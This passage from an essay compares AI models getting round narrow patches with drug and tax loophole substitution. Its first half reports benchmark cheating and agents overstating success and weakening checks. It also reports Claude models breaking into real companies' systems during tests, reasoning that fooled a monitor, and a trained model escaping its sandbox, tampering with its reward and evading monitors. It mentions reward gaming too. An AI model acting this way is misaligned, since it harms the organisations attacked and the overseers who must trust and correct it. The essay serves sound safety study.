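The gap between a model's scores in the ordinary and stricter environments roughly measures how much it gains from looking up answers. Jain reports these results, among others, for a benchmark of code repairs in several programming languages. Each model ran at the highest effort setting Cursor tested.

| Model | Score in the stricter environment | Extra points in the ordinary one |
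|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.1% | 0.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 80.5% | 4.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 82.0% | 9.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 75.2% | 3.8 |
| GPT-5.5 | 74.4% | 3.4 |

The gap grew with each new Claude model but not between the two GPT models. The gap measures how much a model gains by cheating, not how often it tries. A model that can solve a problem honestly gains nothing by looking up the answer, even if it always looks it up. The wording of the task also affects how often models try to cheat. Cursor saw more attempts when it told models to keep working without stopping.

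Rogero, who surveyed this research for MIRI in September 2026, found mixed results on whether more capable models cheat more. In *ImpossibleBench*, they generally did, except for Claude models. *SpecBench*, a test built on long coding tasks, found less cheating among more capable models. In both the Cursor and *ImpossibleBench* results, a whole family of models was the exception, but the family was different in each. Cheating therefore seems to depend on the tasks and on how each company trains its models, as well as on ability.

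Cheating also makes ability harder to measure. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same software. METR was trying to estimate the model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. The estimate was about 11 hours when METR counted cheating attempts as failures, more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes, and 71 hours when it excluded them (95% confidence interval 13 to 11,400 hours). METR did not consider any of these figures a robust measurement.

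These results come from tests in which agents are scored, but coding agents also mislead the people they work for. Rogero cites an August 2026 study in which Transluce, a research organisation, searched records of real coding sessions for agents that exaggerated their success or weakened the checks on their work. Transluce found severe cases in nearly 2% of one collection of sessions.

### Tests that turned out to be connected to the internet

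Developers may think they have closed off an option that is in fact still open to a model. In Anthropic's cybersecurity tests, Claude models were asked to break into fictional targets. The prompts said that the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. In four incidents, Claude models gained unauthorised access to the systems of real organisations.

These models left the test environment and pursued their task in a much larger domain than its designers intended. They were not evading a patch, since nobody had told them which systems were off limits. Yudkowsky's objection that every computer is part of the wider world can sound far-fetched when the example is a transistor that serves as a radio, but these models got out without anything that ingenious.

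Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) described the first three incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. It described the behaviour of the newest model, an internal research model, as somewhat encouraging because the model stopped when it identified its target as real.

By September, Anthropic had changed its view. For *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, researchers restarted the models from various points in the original records, sometimes after changing the evidence the models saw. The research model usually carried on with its attack, so its earlier decision to stop may have been luck. Claude Mythos 5 had said repeatedly that it was in a simulation. When the researchers made it clearer that the systems were real, it more readily acknowledged possible harm but acted much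 as before, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous.

Claude Opus 4.7, by contrast, recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. When the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. A clearer limit might therefore have prevented some of the harm, though probably not all of it.

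Anthropic attributes the incidents to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets the evidence in whatever way lets it continue, and to recklessness in pursuing a narrow task. Separate copies of Mythos 5 that saw the same evidence without the history of the task were much more likely to conclude that the systems were real. Mythos 5's reasoning would also have misled one of the company's newer monitors, which reads what models write as they think. The monitor accepted that the environment was simulated.

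In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, were still willing to about 30% of the time. The newer models took such actions only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated, so the result is a poor guide to what they would do on the real internet.

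Anthropic now advises testers to write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". If the connection turns out to be open, the first sentence still applies, but the second leaves the model with a false belief and no instruction to stay offline.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that in a separate incident in July 2026, agents found a similar unintended channel within days of the company closing the first one they had used.

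### Training models to leave a task unfinished

Because boundaries can fail, developers also want models that don't look for gaps in them, but training can easily teach the opposite. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a model that the company deliberately trained on 80 of its training environments where models had cheated or could have. In simulated tests, this model broke out of its closed environment, tampered with its own reward and tried to get around safety monitors so that it could cheat. Neither the same model before this training nor several models that Anthropic had released misbehaved as much.

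This comparison gives some support to Gui's view that models learn to search for answers when training environments accidentally contain them. But all 80 environments allowed cheating, so the experiment doesn't show how much effect a few such environments would have among many ones that don't.

By spring 2026, Anthropic was producing training environments faster than it could vet them. It stopped all changes for about a month and flagged more than 10% of the environments in use for problems including reward hacking, broken tasks and configuration errors. Its automatic checks had already caught some flawed environments, but human reviewers had dismissed the warnings as false alarms.

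Rewarding good behaviour directly can also go wrong. In February 2026, Anthropic found that a model in training was gaming a reward for honesty by adding excessive disclaimers. It was also writing notes to "the reviewer" in tasks that had no reviewer. Anthropic discarded three days of training, changed the environments and resumed from an earlier version of the model. This removed what the model had learned, whereas a patch would have blocked only one way of acting on it. But it works only if developers notice the problem while they still have a clean version to go back to.

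In another method, inoculation prompting, developers tell a model during training that cheating is allowed, so that if it cheats, it doesn't learn to disobey. Rogero reports that the method has had some success, but that researchers have found gaps in it and nobody fully understands why it works.

According to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*, Microsoft's draft code for its own models, published in September 2026, ranks human control above finishing a task and requires a model to fail the task rather than work around the rules. If a model learned this rule as intended, the rule would cover workarounds that nobody had foreseen, which no list of patches can do. The model would still have to recognise that it was working around something, and Mythos 5 shows how a model can reason its way out of recognising this. Microsoft had not yet used the draft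 in training, so there is no evidence of how well it works.

### What companies choose to publish

Outsiders know about most of these cases only because a company looked for them and chose to disclose them. The first two organisations Anthropic managed to reach after its models had broken into their systems had not noticed. Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 test runs, missed some records, including those of the fourth incident. The company later searched roughly 481 million records and found no other case as serious.

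These totals don't show how often models misbehave. The first three incidents involved six runs, about one in 23,500 of those Anthropic searched, but in many of the other runs the model may never have come into contact with a real system. The incidents also involved different models on different tasks, and Anthropic warns that they were not a controlled comparison.

Outside evaluators have limited independence. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol before publication. METR says the review did not change its conclusions, but that OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusions about risk that relied on private information. METR therefore warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

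METR found it somewhat reassuring that Sol misbehaved openly, because this suggested that OpenAI would also detect worse problems. METR might become more concerned if future models showed much less misbehaviour, because those models could have learned to avoid detection. It adds that the usual pre-release testing cannot settle whether models have done this without deep access to the company's internal systems.

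## What people do when a law forbids one route

Laws are public, and so are many records of what people did after a law changed, whereas companies choose what to publish about their models. Arbital mentions people who barely comply with a new law but gives no examples. Drug control and tax law offer many, and governments have tried both narrow and broad rules in each area.

### Bans on named drugs

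If a government bans a drug by name, chemists can sell a slightly different molecule until the government bans that too. The UN Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC, 2026) announced in August that it had received reports of more than 1,500 new psychoactive substances, most of them imitations of older drugs. According to UNODC's *World Drug Report 2026* (2026), 755 were on the world market in 2024, including 118 that were new that year. The European Union's drugs agency was monitoring 1,050 at the end of 2025, including 50 that had first appeared in Europe that year (EUDA, *European Drug Report 2026*, 2026).

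These totals don't show why chemists made the drugs, since they might also have wanted something cheaper or stronger. The order in which drugs replace one another is better evidence. Rock, Treble and Copeland (2026), in *Legislating novel psychoactive substances*, counted the drugs that laboratories detected after deaths in England, Wales and Northern Ireland. Their figures for five synthetic cannabinoids, which are laboratory-made imitations of cannabis, include these:

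| Compound | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5F-ADB | 50 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 5F-MDMB-PICA | 1 | 22 | 14 | 3 | 0 |
| 4F-MDMB-BINACA | 3 | 16 | 18 | 2 | 0 |
| MDMB-4en-PINACA | 0 | 11 | 41 | 23 | 7 |
| ADB-BUTINACA | 0 | 0 | 0 | 33 | 1 |

China, long the main source of drugs like 5F-ADB, banned it in 2018. Detections of 5F-ADB fell from 50 to 5 within a year, while combined detections of the next three compounds in the table rose from 4 to 49. One of these, 5F-MDMB-PICA, is 5F-ADB with one nitrogen atom replaced by carbon. British law already prohibited the sale of all these compounds, so the makers were probably responding to China's ban.

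In 2021, China banned synthetic cannabinoids as a class, and British detections of all such drugs fell from 112 that year to 14 the next. Three of those 14 were of two compounds outside the Chinese definition, so near substitutes still existed, but few had reached British users by 2022. Some makers have since moved, and the EUDA reports signs of production in Europe, including a 2023 seizure of 148 kilograms of a chemical that can be made into several of the banned drugs.

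Substitutes can also appear before a ban takes effect. HHC, a chemically modified form of a natural cannabis compound, came under international control in December 2025. EUDA describes similar drugs as replacements for HHC, and 11 of the 16 new drugs of this type that it lists for 2025 had appeared before December. Several European countries had already banned HHC, and sellers could anticipate the international ban.

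Makers of older drugs do the same with ingredients. When governments control a chemical used to make amphetamine or MDMA, producers switch to what EUDA calls designer precursors, which closely resemble the controlled chemical and usually have no known legitimate use.

### Whether bans on fentanyls led to nitazenes

A class ban describes a family of molecules instead of naming each one. Suppose chemists can attach any of ten groups of atoms at each of four positions on a drug. That makes 10⁴ = 10,000 possible drugs, and one class ban can cover them all.

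The US Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) banned substances related to fentanyl, a powerful opioid, in this way in 2018, and China followed in May 2019. The DEA's definition covers, for instance, any molecule in which another single ring replaces one particular ring of fentanyl. New fentanyl variants became rarer, which EUDA attributes partly to legal controls.

Another family of opioids, the nitazenes, began to spread in 2019. They have a different chemical skeleton, so the class bans didn't cover them, but they act on the same receptors in the brain. A Swiss company had already made them in the late 1950s as possible painkillers. According to UNODC's *Opioids: Emerging threats*, at least 34 nitazenes have turned up in 37 countries. EUDA says they have largely replaced fentanyl variants in Europe.

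The timing fits the claim that the bans caused the shift, but researchers differ in how strongly they state it. *In vitro structure–activity relationships and forensic case series* describes new kinds of opioid as emerging "in response to" the class bans, whereas *Detection of Nitazenes (2-Benzylbenzimidazoles)* says only that the bans "have been associated with" them. A medical article quoted in ACSH's *Is the Result of 'Fentanyl Chemicals' Crackdown, Deadlier Nitazenes?* calls the makers' motives unclear and suggests that regulation may have pushed them towards different ingredients. None of these sources compares similar markets with and without a ban.

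Nitazenes did not displace fentanyl in the United States. DEA (2025) reports that its laboratories had analysed 1,048 samples containing nitazenes since January 2020, compared with about 60,000 samples of fentanyl powder and tablets. This is compatible with the explanation, because fentanyl itself had been under control for decades, so a ban on its variants gave people already trafficking it little new reason to switch. The bans mattered more to makers whose business depended on selling drugs that were not yet banned.

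A second test came in July 2025, when China banned nitazenes as a class. UNODC (2026) reports that detections of another opioid family, the orphines, rose afterwards, and calls the pattern "consistent with adaptive substitution". But the best-known orphine, cychlorphine, had been spreading since 2024. China had by then controlled ten individual nitazenes, and EUDA's *Rapid drug market shifts create new risks and challenge Europe’s preparedness* had warned that this might redirect the market to other families. The class ban may therefore have sped up a change that had already begun.

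A class ban based on chemical structure can prohibit a molecule that nobody has tested, even if it would have made a good medicine. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, reported in 2021 that listing substances one at a time requires evidence about each of them, which reduces the risk of putting one in the wrong category.

### The UK's ban by default

In May 2016, the UK went further with the Psychoactive Substances Act, which prohibits supplying anything that can affect someone's mental state by stimulating or depressing the nervous system, unless the law exempts it. Exemptions include food, alcohol, nicotine, caffeine, medicines and drugs that older laws already control. The Act resembles the whitelists proposed for AI, except that it punishes people for choosing unlisted options instead of making those options unavailable.

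One aim of the UK's Psychoactive Substances Act 2016 was to stop sellers from replacing each banned drug with a new legal one. The Home Office's *Review of the Psychoactive Substances Act 2016* (2018) concluded that the Act had largely achieved its main aims. Police identified 332 retailers that had stopped selling the drugs and 31 specialist shops that had closed. Use fell considerably among adults, mainly those aged 16 to 24. But street dealers took over much of the trade, use remained high among prisoners and homeless people, and new substances kept appearing.

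The Home Office suggested two reasons for the new substances. Britain's older drug law carries heavier penalties, so dealers could still gain from a molecule that only the new Act covered. Makers also sell worldwide, and a new molecule might be legal elsewhere. The review had no comparison group, because the ban covered the whole country at once.

Later figures on deaths look worse. *Deaths from novel psychoactive substances in England, Wales and Northern Ireland* (Deen, Claridge and colleagues, 2021) reports that drugs still legal just before the Act were detected in 91 deaths in the three years before it and 202 in the three years after, while other drug deaths rose by 8%. Detections of stimulants fell from 36 to 8, but detections of synthetic cannabinoids rose from 38 to 157. The Home Office, using other data and a shorter period, had found fewer deaths in England and Wales and more in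 Scotland. Deaths can rise while use falls if the remaining users are more vulnerable or the drugs are stronger.

Rock and colleagues think Chinese law affected the British supply more than British law did. Data on mephedrone, a stimulant, support this view. The UK banned mephedrone in 2010, yet laboratories detected it in 25 to 34 deaths every year from 2011 to 2015. The number fell to 7 in 2016, after China banned the drug in October 2015. The UK's new Act also came into force in 2016, but it didn't apply to mephedrone, which was already illegal.

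Rock and colleagues also suggest that the Act led stimulant users to return to cocaine. Cocaine detections rose from 597 in 2016 to 1,779 in 2022, but they had already more than doubled between 2010 and 2015. The Home Office found too little evidence to say whether the general population had switched. Any users who did switch chose a drug that was illegal throughout rather than exploiting a loophole, and a broad ban can leave such illegal substitutes available even if it removes every legal one.

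The Act made the law somewhat less clear. Deen and colleagues note that critics thought its definition might cover flowers, perfume and church incense. The Home Office found no evidence of harm to exempt trades, but some defendants who sold nitrous oxide for recreation argued that it was exempt as a medicine. The Court of Appeal disagreed, because the canisters were not made for medical use.

Germany's law of the same year banned classes of new drugs but did not punish people for buying or possessing them for personal use. In *Taking the cat-and-mouse game to the next level*, researchers interviewed 193 users, care workers and law enforcement officers. Most said that little had changed for users in practice, although the law affected the market.

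### Specific and general tax rules

Tax law often sets exact thresholds, which makes near substitutes easy to see. From 1747, England charged no per-window tax on a house with nine windows but sixpence per window on a house with ten, so the tenth window cost the owner five shillings a year. Wallace Oates and Robert Schwab, in *The Window Tax* (2015), found that houses clustered at nine windows and just below the next two thresholds.

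In the 1980s and 1990s, some British companies paid bonuses in gold bars to avoid National Insurance, a tax on wages. As the government extended the tax to one kind of asset after another, companies switched to others, such as diamonds, fine wine and a form of platinum. In 1998, Parliament adopted a broader rule covering assets that employees could readily turn into cash.

Another specific rule limits how much interest companies can deduct from their taxable profits. A multinational can reduce its tax by having a subsidiary in a low-tax country lend to one in a high-tax country. Thiess Büttner and colleagues (2012) studied the foreign subsidiaries of German multinationals and found that limits on such deductions reduced lending within the group but increased borrowing from outside it. Outside borrowing was only a partial substitute, because interest paid to a bank leaves the group.

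Under general rules, courts instead consider what an arrangement is for. In 2004, the banks UBS and Deutsche Bank paid bonuses in shares of companies set up for the scheme, using a tax exemption for shares that employees might have to forfeit. At UBS, employees would lose the shares if the London stock market rose above a certain level within about three weeks. In 2016, the UK Supreme Court ruled that the exemption did not cover shares whose forfeiture conditions had no business purpose. The scheme complied with the law's wording, but the court interpreted that wording in light of what Parliament intended.

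The UK also introduced a General Anti-Abuse Rule in 2013. It applies only to arrangements that nobody could reasonably regard as reasonable. Graham Aaronson, the lawyer whose 2011 report led to the rule, had advised against a broader one because it might interfere with sensible tax planning. An independent panel gave its first opinion under the rule in 2017. The case involved a scheme that again rewarded employees with gold, and the panel found it unreasonable.

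These cases show that a general rule can defeat a scheme its drafters never described. Nobody can count the schemes that such rules deterred, because people never tried them. A general rule can also be harder to apply than a specific one, since a taxpayer can count windows but may need a lawyer to judge what is reasonable. The banks' case took twelve years to settle, and lower courts disagreed about it.

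### When a substitute is close enough

The cost of switching helps to explain these differences. If a scheme saves a company £100,000 in tax and redesigning it costs £10,000, the company will probably respond to a ban by redesigning it. If the next redesign would cost £150,000, the company would do better to pay the tax.

Replacing a nitrogen atom or swapping gold for diamonds was cheap, and the substitute did nearly the same job. Moving a laboratory to Europe or borrowing from a bank cost more. Broader rules removed the cheapest substitutes, but they worked less well where profits could cover a bigger change or people were willing to break the law.

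This supports Arbital's claim for narrow bans on profitable conduct, but not as a universal rule. Failed bans, like failed patches, make better stories than successful ones, so the best-documented cases may exaggerate how often substitution happens.

### How far people resemble a search program

A machine may not share people's reasons for obeying the law. In a trial with about 100,000 late-paying British taxpayers, Michael Hallsworth and colleagues (2017) found that the share who paid rose by about five percentage points when a letter said that nine in ten people paid on time and the recipient was in the minority. The letter changed neither the tax nor the penalties. A system that only maximized its score would have had no reason to respond, so people's past responses to laws may understate how persistently such a system would look for loopholes.

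A company that finds a tax loophole also has to consider that a court may close it years later and demand the tax, whereas an AI system that gets round an ordinary patch normally keeps its reward. Developers could add a judge that considers a rule's purpose, but a system that trains against that judge can learn its mistakes much faster than companies learn a court's.

In other ways, people in a market may search harder than one machine does. Thousands of chemists and tax advisers compete, and others can copy whatever works, so a ban can fail if one of them finds a substitute, even if most give up. The family's robot has no such competitors, though a company that runs many copies of a model and trains on their successes comes closer to a market. Language models that exploited simulated regulations produced some of the same near copies without chemists or tax advisers, but in a much simpler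 world.
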